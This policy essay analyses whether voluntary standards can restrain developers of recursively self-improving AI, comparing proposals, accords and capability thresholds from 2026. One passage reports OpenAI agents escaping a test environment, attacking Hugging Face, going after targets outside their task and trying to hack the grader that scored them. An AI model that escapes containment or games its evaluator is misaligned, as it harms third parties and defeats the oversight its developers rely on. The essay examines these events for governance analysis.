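# Whether voluntary industry standards can bind developers of recursively self-improving AI

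## What would it mean for a voluntary standard to bind a developer of self-improving AI?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems, which then do more of that work. The idea was speculative for most of AI's history, but by 2026 the largest AI companies were publishing figures on it, and some of their leaders wanted to slow it down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

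A slowdown on those terms relies on a voluntary standard, a shared written rule that a company may adopt or drop without breaking any law. Whether such a rule can restrain the companies that write it depends on which activity it would cover and what counts as restraint.

### How one model helps to build the next

A frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) starts a new model with ideas, such as a different mix of training data or a more efficient way to run the same calculation. Engineers turn these ideas into code, and researchers test them in many small experiments because a full-size training run is too expensive to use on a guess. The changes that help go into the main run, where the model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data (pretraining) and then practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them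 well (reinforcement learning). Staff watch the run for faults, test the finished model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and decide who may use it. Often the company's own researchers get it first (internal deployment). They then start the cycle again, using the new model as a tool to develop the next one.

AI now does part of the work at each of these steps, but very unevenly. It is furthest along in writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. AI is nearly as far along in small experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold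 in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

The best figures for the training stage come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long pieces of work with software tools, succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The rate for analysis was 58%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

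The ideas behind new models still come mostly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

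### Assistance, partial automation and full RSI

In AI-assisted research, a person directs each step and uses a model as a tool. Partial automation begins when a model completes whole steps unaided, while people still choose the questions, judge the results and approve the large runs. In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI builds its successors with little or no human involvement.

The companies do not use the term "recursive self-improvement" consistently. Anthropic reserves it for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says no one has built one yet. OpenAI's November report uses it for AI accelerating the development of future AI, which is already under way. Ten weeks earlier, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that agents doing several days' worth of a researcher's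 work was "not recursive self-improvement". A promise to limit recursive self-improvement could therefore cover most of what these companies do, or nothing they do yet, depending on which definition its drafters use.

The step from partial automation to full RSI matters because of some arithmetic that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work (measured in time) by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then goes faster by a factor of

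1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole goes about 1.98 times as fast, and if it does 90%, about 9.2 times. If AI does a share *p* of the work, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the AI is, so people limit the pace as long as they reserve some slow step for themselves. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck once staff were producing far more code. Under full RSI the human share falls towards zero, and Anthropic expects the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods to determine the pace instead.

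### What the measurements show

Anthropic's 80% figure is weak evidence for this purpose because it counts lines of code and leaves out who decided what to build. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff surveys have problems too. The median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR objected to a similar survey's sample size and framing, and to the difficulty of getting calibrated answers (METR, 2026).

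OpenAI's task figures come closer, since they concern work that researchers hand over to agents. Between March and October 2026, estimated unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the rise may come from the choice of tasks. People who have learned what an agent can do may stop giving it other tasks, which would raise the success rate with no change in the model. A completed task also does not equal a unit of scientific progress. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such metrics because the least automatable tasks take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

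METR's time horizon measures the length of benchmark task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 the horizon was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are those of a newcomer to the project. An expert who knew the code would often be much quicker. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin objected that a benchmark a computer can score leaves out most of the need for judgement, and that METR had drawn its human comparison group from a small and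 biased sample of its peers.

Real work does look harder than the benchmark tasks. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is a few hours at most, far below 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam used a stricter bar of 80% success and found task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from the benchmark give lengths 33 to 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's figures grew more slowly than those extrapolations predict, so METR's doubling time probably doesn't apply to the pace of research.

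The most direct attempt to measure that pace is a study METR published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also named weaknesses in the study, including an index built from easily checked tasks and a baseline period that may have been unusually slow.

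A larger difficulty is that Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers of the public version have no good way to tell how far the two accounts conflict.

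Some researchers see only useful software here. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that AI-written code is helpful but falls short of "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, 2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, August 2026), by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, makes a more detailed case. It describes an experiment that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats.

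The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the result is compatible with one from Anthropic that seems to show the opposite. There, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one and closed 97% of a measured performance gap, where two human researchers had closed 23%. But people had chosen that problem and written the scoring rubric. Agents seem to do very well when someone gives them a score to improve, and much worse when they must judge for themselves what is worth pursuing.

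The sceptics are probably right that full RSI has not begun, and the companies agree with them. But there is already something for a standard to restrain. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, which the sceptics call ordinary tool use. A standard that applied only to AI systems working without people would not restrain that acceleration.

### Why research is harder to slow than release

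Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. It has to constrain the many decisions about experiments, chips and staff that together set the pace of research. Developers make nearly all of these decisions before any customer sees a model. A product release, by contrast, has a date, customers and competitors can examine the product, and a government can order the company to withdraw it.

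In the METR study, much of the acceleration showed up in three unreleased models whose training Anthropic finished between July and October 2026. A rule about release would not have applied to any of them while they stayed inside the company. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes a slowdown, argued in a June 2026 post reproduced by Simon Willison (2026) that a company that leads the field and wants the frontier to stand still should stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it, which is the opposite of keeping a strong model from the public while using it in-house.

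Limits inside a company can also fail to slow research if computing power moves to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs of critical hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. By these figures, Astra-class work had taken about a quarter of the total, and the total shrank by only about 2%. OpenAI imposed the restriction for security, not to slow research, so a rule aimed at pace might do better. But if the rule restricted only one model, the company could still use the chips for the next most useful work.

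A voluntary standard is harder to enforce if developers can hide violations. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos, and thinks the incentive to defect secretly is enormous. Outsiders can assess risks inside a company when it lets them. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside the four companies.

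### From company policy to treaty

People use the word "standard" loosely for several kinds of rule. A company's own policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, binds the least because the company writes it, interprets it and can revise it. In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise in front of the public and one another. A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something, such as how to count the research tasks that AI completes unaided, but even a very exact one may not require anyone to act on the result.

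A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry funds and staffs to set rules for its members, and it may discipline them. It allows someone other than the company to rule that the company broke its commitments. A statute applies to every company within a state's jurisdiction, whether or not the company agreed, and courts or agencies can impose penalties. A treaty binds states, which must then control their own companies through domestic law.

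A voluntary standard can become mandatory. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants this to happen to the companies' own frameworks, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. Lehane wants industry-led standards to complement federal law rather than replace it.

### Five tests of binding

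A voluntary standard is not legally binding, but it can bind a company in practice if it makes the company go slower than it otherwise would. Restraint alone doesn't show that a rule is binding, because a company can also choose to slow down. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI chose when it began, what it covered and when it ended. In this practical sense, a rule binds to the extent that it passes five tests.

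1. The duty is specific. An outsider can read the rule and tell which acts would break it. Anthropic's own minimum for a credible pause is that it specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.
2. Breach can be detected. Rivals, auditors or officials need some means of verification, that is, of finding out whether a company is doing what it promised, and the company must not control everything they see or publish.
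3. Breach costs more than it gains. If a company expects to gain *G* by cheating, faces a probability *q* of getting caught, and would then lose *L*, cheating stops paying when *q* × *L* exceeds *G*. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. Fines count towards *L*, and so do lost customers, departing staff and rivals who abandon their own restraint.
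4. The party cannot cheaply rewrite or leave the rule. A company that can amend its promise the week before the promise bites has made a forecast of its own behaviour and little more.
5. The rule covers the rivals that matter. Anthropic's view of a pause by one company alone is that it would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint one.

Statutes and treaties can fail these tests as well. A law that no agency has the staff to enforce fails on cost, and a national law fails on coverage if the strongest competitor trains its models abroad. A voluntary standard has a particular disadvantage on the fourth test because developers are free to leave it. It would need some means other than law to deter them from leaving.

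## What have AI developers proposed and signed?

Between June and November 2026, AI developers published at least six proposals for restraining frontier AI and signed two joint texts, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither signed text limits the pace of research or sets a penalty for a breach. Limits on pace appear only in the proposals, and a government would have to impose any real penalty they include.

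### Anthropic's slowdown and Google's standards body

In June, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* for a slowdown that the leading developers would carry out together and could verify. It set out minimum terms for a credible pause but offered no agreement for companies to sign, so every developer, including Anthropic, remained free to continue until the others agreed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued in a June essay for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The essay came before the autumn's voluntary schemes and shows that he thought AI safety required legislation, not only voluntary standards.

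In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a milder arrangement in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The US government had abruptly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model about a month earlier, and much of the industry wanted a more orderly way to vet models. Hassabis suggested a standards body resembling FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices US brokerage firms under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

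At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from AI agents. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule would cover frontier models from every country, whether open or closed, and would exempt start-ups and academic systems.

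The penalty in Hassabis's plan, exclusion from the US market, would probably outweigh what a company could gain by skipping a test. But it would affect only companies that wanted to release something. A developer could train a model, use it in-house to build the next one, and never submit it for review, so the plan would not limit the pace of research.

The voluntary stage has a weaker incentive. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset" because it would mark a lab as one that matters. Prestige might attract a newcomer looking for customers, but it gives a company little reason to keep submitting models after a bad result. Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to take part. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called SpaceXAI) still endorsed the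 essay within a day. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the same month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment during a safety test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and code. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

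The attack became the main evidence for the proposals that followed, though it supports some of them better than others. OpenAI has said that the incident was not a direct result of recursive self-improvement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). It was a failure to contain and monitor agents, which a company could try to fix without slowing its research. Amodei's case for slowing down also depends on the premise that capabilities are now growing faster than developers can learn to prevent this kind of behaviour. He thinks this has been true since about the summer, because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He also points out that milder incidents happened at other companies, including his own.

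The attack is stronger evidence against relying on release rules alone, because the agents did their damage during a test. A review in the last month before a product launch would normally come after such testing.

### The September proposals

OpenAI responded on 9 September with a paper by Lehane that called on Congress to write mandatory safety requirements for the handful of companies at the frontier. Meanwhile, those companies would start writing their own standards, "with or without government support". Lehane thought monitoring was the most urgent subject. He wanted developers to be required to watch for models that pursue an objective in unintended ways, and to demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place. OpenAI's own monitoring was to include models used internally. He also wanted developers to be required to notify promptly, in writing, any organisation whose security a model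 had breached during development or evaluation, as had happened to Hugging Face.

The same paper called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane wrote that if a company could not meet certain safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities, the safety bars should come first. But he did not specify a measurement, a threshold, or who would have the authority to declare that a company had crossed it. In the meantime, OpenAI would make that decision under its own Preparedness Framework.

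Lehane endorsed two California bills that could add some of the outside scrutiny that the voluntary part lacks, and he did not present that part as sufficient. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision.

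Amodei published his own three-step plan three days later, and said companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order. The first step is to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's (2026) *We Must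 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Evaluators make it possible to check a promise to slow research, but companies would make that promise in Amodei's next step, which he calls democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei did not define the rate in announcing the plan, or say what would make progress unchecked. He conceded that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Because legislation takes time, he wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards in parallel, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

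The last step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei considered a worldwide pause unlikely. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, to give themselves room to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. If the lead over China is small, companies in democracies can slow down only a little before Amodei would want them to speed up.

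Within that ceiling, the plan would let training continue. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. But a company that disagreed with its evaluators about what was adequate would face no stated penalty unless governments added one.

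Altman and Musk both endorsed the call. Musk said, however, that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he was describing his own company's intentions, he was endorsing a limit on release rather than the limit on research that Amodei wanted.

In a paper of 21 September, OpenAI then asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models and for AI that helps build its successors. The work would run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, together with national industry bodies. It would build on a network of AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya.

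Constantin lists three areas that these standards could cover. The first is measurement, including how much autonomous research happens inside an AI company. The second is human oversight, such as deciding when automated research needs immediate human review. The third is a common system for classifying, tracking and reporting incidents. OpenAI also wanted secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about new vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

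These ideas address self-improvement more directly than anything in Hassabis's plan. Standard measurements would let an outsider compare two companies, which is impossible while each one chooses its own figures. A rule on human review could also slow research somewhat by keeping a slow human step in the process. But OpenAI ruled out using the standards as licences, approval requirements or mandatory reviews before release, so a company could measure a dangerous acceleration exactly as prescribed and still carry on. OpenAI left each government to decide whether to put the standards into law.

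*Building standards for the next phase of AI* repeats OpenAI's position that no one should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. The paper's first goal is to navigate the next period of progress by building an automated AI researcher, while finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. These positions are compatible only if people have a real role in that loop, which depends largely on a review standard that nobody has yet written.

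### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up the body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

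The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The fullest account of that plan is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn that relays The Information's reporting. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus within the industry before the government did more. The Authority therefore follows FINRA in using industry funding and staff but, unlike FINRA, has no government regulator overseeing it.

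The working group has given the planned body four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

None of these tasks directly concerns the pace of research, but the third could affect it. Some of the companies' existing policies promise to slow or stop at certain thresholds, and each company now interprets its own promises. If an outside body had the authority to interpret them, companies would find it harder to change their meaning when convenient.

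The group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with frontier models, and wanted to add further tests to its programme.

Membership was unsettled too. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round, but they could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold. Some people in the industry feared a barrier to entry, with three leading companies writing rules for competitors who had little say in them. For anyone who wants the standard to bind, the opposite danger is that a company just below the threshold could catch up while the members held back.

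The founders seem to want political support from both parties. Candidates for the senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes's and Christiano's other roles could create conflicts of interest that would need managing. METR evaluates the companies that would fund the Authority and might seek its certification, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

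The reports do not set out any enforcement powers, as Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It is unclear whether the Authority could fine a member, publish a finding against it or expel it. Expulsion is the obvious penalty for a membership body, but it would be awkward here because expelling any of the three founders would remove a third of the companies that set it up. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to answer public concern.

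As of early December 2026, the Authority still appears to be at the planning stage. A news aggregator reported in October that the Authority had launched, but no established news organisation seems to have confirmed this, and the companies' target for launching it extends into early 2027.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Its title reflects an executive order of the same day, in which Trump told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord fills one page. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

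1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
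4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies themselves would write most of the detail.

The accord covers more of a company's work than Hassabis's plan does because its controls apply during training, and its clause on hacking plainly addresses what happened at Hugging Face. But none of the four layers requires a company to train more slowly, stop at a threshold, or refrain from using a new model in its own research. A developer could satisfy all of them while developing AI as fast as its chips allow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

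The companies also largely control how their compliance is checked. The accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could pass very different tests and both claim to comply. The external auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the four layers do not require the auditor's findings to be published.

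Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports. The accord's text does say that it may make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations over time. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name its members or explain what it would do.

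The six business signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed. Several other business leaders attended the meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir.

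Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord, though they had opposed the regulator that the White House considered earlier. Its light terms are probably a large part of the reason it covers their two important companies, which might have stayed out of a stricter scheme. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

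In November Amodei wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which is generous to the accord. An auditor who visits for a few weeks and sees only what the company chooses to show would satisfy its third layer, whereas Amodei's evaluators are supposed to have lasting access to the daily work of training.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened on 9 November. About fifty people took part, including Altman, Amodei and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers of advanced models promised to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. They also promised to set up mechanisms for shutting the systems down and to strengthen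 their internal oversight.

Governments, developers and researchers would together create a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control over AI systems. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. They would also strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

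In principle, this gives outsiders more information about developers than the White House accord does. If results were public, a rival or a journalist could notice when a developer had stopped submitting its models, and whistleblowers can report things that an invited evaluator never sees. However, most of it still has to be built, and the duties concern safety information and emergency control. A shutdown mechanism might stop an agent that has escaped from a test, but it would not slow a research programme that was working as its managers intended.

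According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the Élysée's announcement contains neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The promise to clarify liability could eventually make developers pay for some failures, but only after governments had changed or interpreted their laws. Even then, a developer that broke a promise without causing harm would owe nothing.

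Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil-society groups:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

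BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Nvidia and xAI are also not on the list of signatories. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but are not among the six states that signed. The US Treasury secretary also attended. The call remains open to new signatories.

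OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. If either company slowed its research, some of the competitors best placed to overtake it would have no obligation under either text to do the same.

By November, Amodei was looking to legislation to limit the pace of AI development. His second essay outlines principles for a frontier AI law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It describes actions by Anthropic as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still regarded a complete stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable.

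### The instruments compared

In the table, "sanction" means a penalty set out in the instrument itself. It excludes bad publicity, which could follow a breach of any of the instruments.

| Instrument and status | Main duty | Limits research pace? | Coverage | Checking | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call, June (proposal) | Slow down jointly under agreed conditions | Yes, but no rate set | Leading developers | Required, method left open | None set |
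| Hassabis's standards body, July (proposal) | Submit models for testing up to 30 days before release | No | Frontier models from any country; start-ups and academic systems exempt | Tests by the body | None at first; later, no US deployment without a pass |
| OpenAI's paper of 9 September (proposal) | Monitor models, disclose breaches, agree when to slow or stop | In principle, but no threshold set | A handful of frontier developers | Independent assessment, preferably under federal law | None for the voluntary part |
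| Amodei's three steps, 12 September (Anthropic has adopted the first) | Admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate on standards and pace | Yes, but no rate set | Frontier developers in democracies, then other countries | Embedded evaluators | None, unless governments add one |
| OpenAI's paper of 21 September (proposal) | Use common measurements, human-review rules and incident reports | Not directly; human review might slow it | Frontier developers in participating countries | Common benchmarks and reporting | None, unless governments write the standards into law |
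| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Follow shared rules on testing, incidents and audits | No direct limit reported | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; wider membership undecided | Certified auditors; the Authority's own testing role undecided | Not set out |
| White House accord, 29 September (signed) | Maintain four layers of controls and audits | No | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | None |
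| Paris Call, 9 November (signed) | Disclose risks, allow evaluation, build shutdown mechanisms | No | Ten companies and six states, without Google, Meta, the US or China | Independent experts and a public repository of results | None |

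## Can a limit on self-improvement be written precisely enough to follow or break?

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits on the pace of AI research without giving a number. Setting a number requires choosing what to measure. The main candidates are what a model can do, how much faster research is going, how much of the work people review, how much computing power goes into automated research, and how long a new model must wait before it helps build the next. The last two are the easiest to define exactly, but they are only loosely connected to how fast AI improves. A company could therefore fully comply with such a rule and slow down very little.

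### The thresholds companies already use

The largest developers' safety policies already contain trigger thresholds, which are measured levels of capability or risk at which a developer has promised to slow, stop or add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes self-improvement among the tracked capabilities for which the company promises "thresholds we can measure".

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching the threshold triggers security controls, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI could reach it, tighten security around its models and continue at the same pace.

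If a model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post, quotes the definition. A model reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

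According to the same post, Anthropic has used a twofold speed-up as a threshold, while OpenAI uses a fivefold one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also had a lower threshold, met when a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This is easier to picture than a speed-up, but a company could claim its model falls short by pointing to any part of the job the model does badly.

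Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model would reach one level if it had already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, but the policy gave no figure for "substantially". A model would reach another if it could replace, at a comparable cost, any Google team working on improving AI. Version 3.1, from April 2026, groups the research thresholds with those for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and adds a class of Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judges the new version an improvement overall but finds that Google still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

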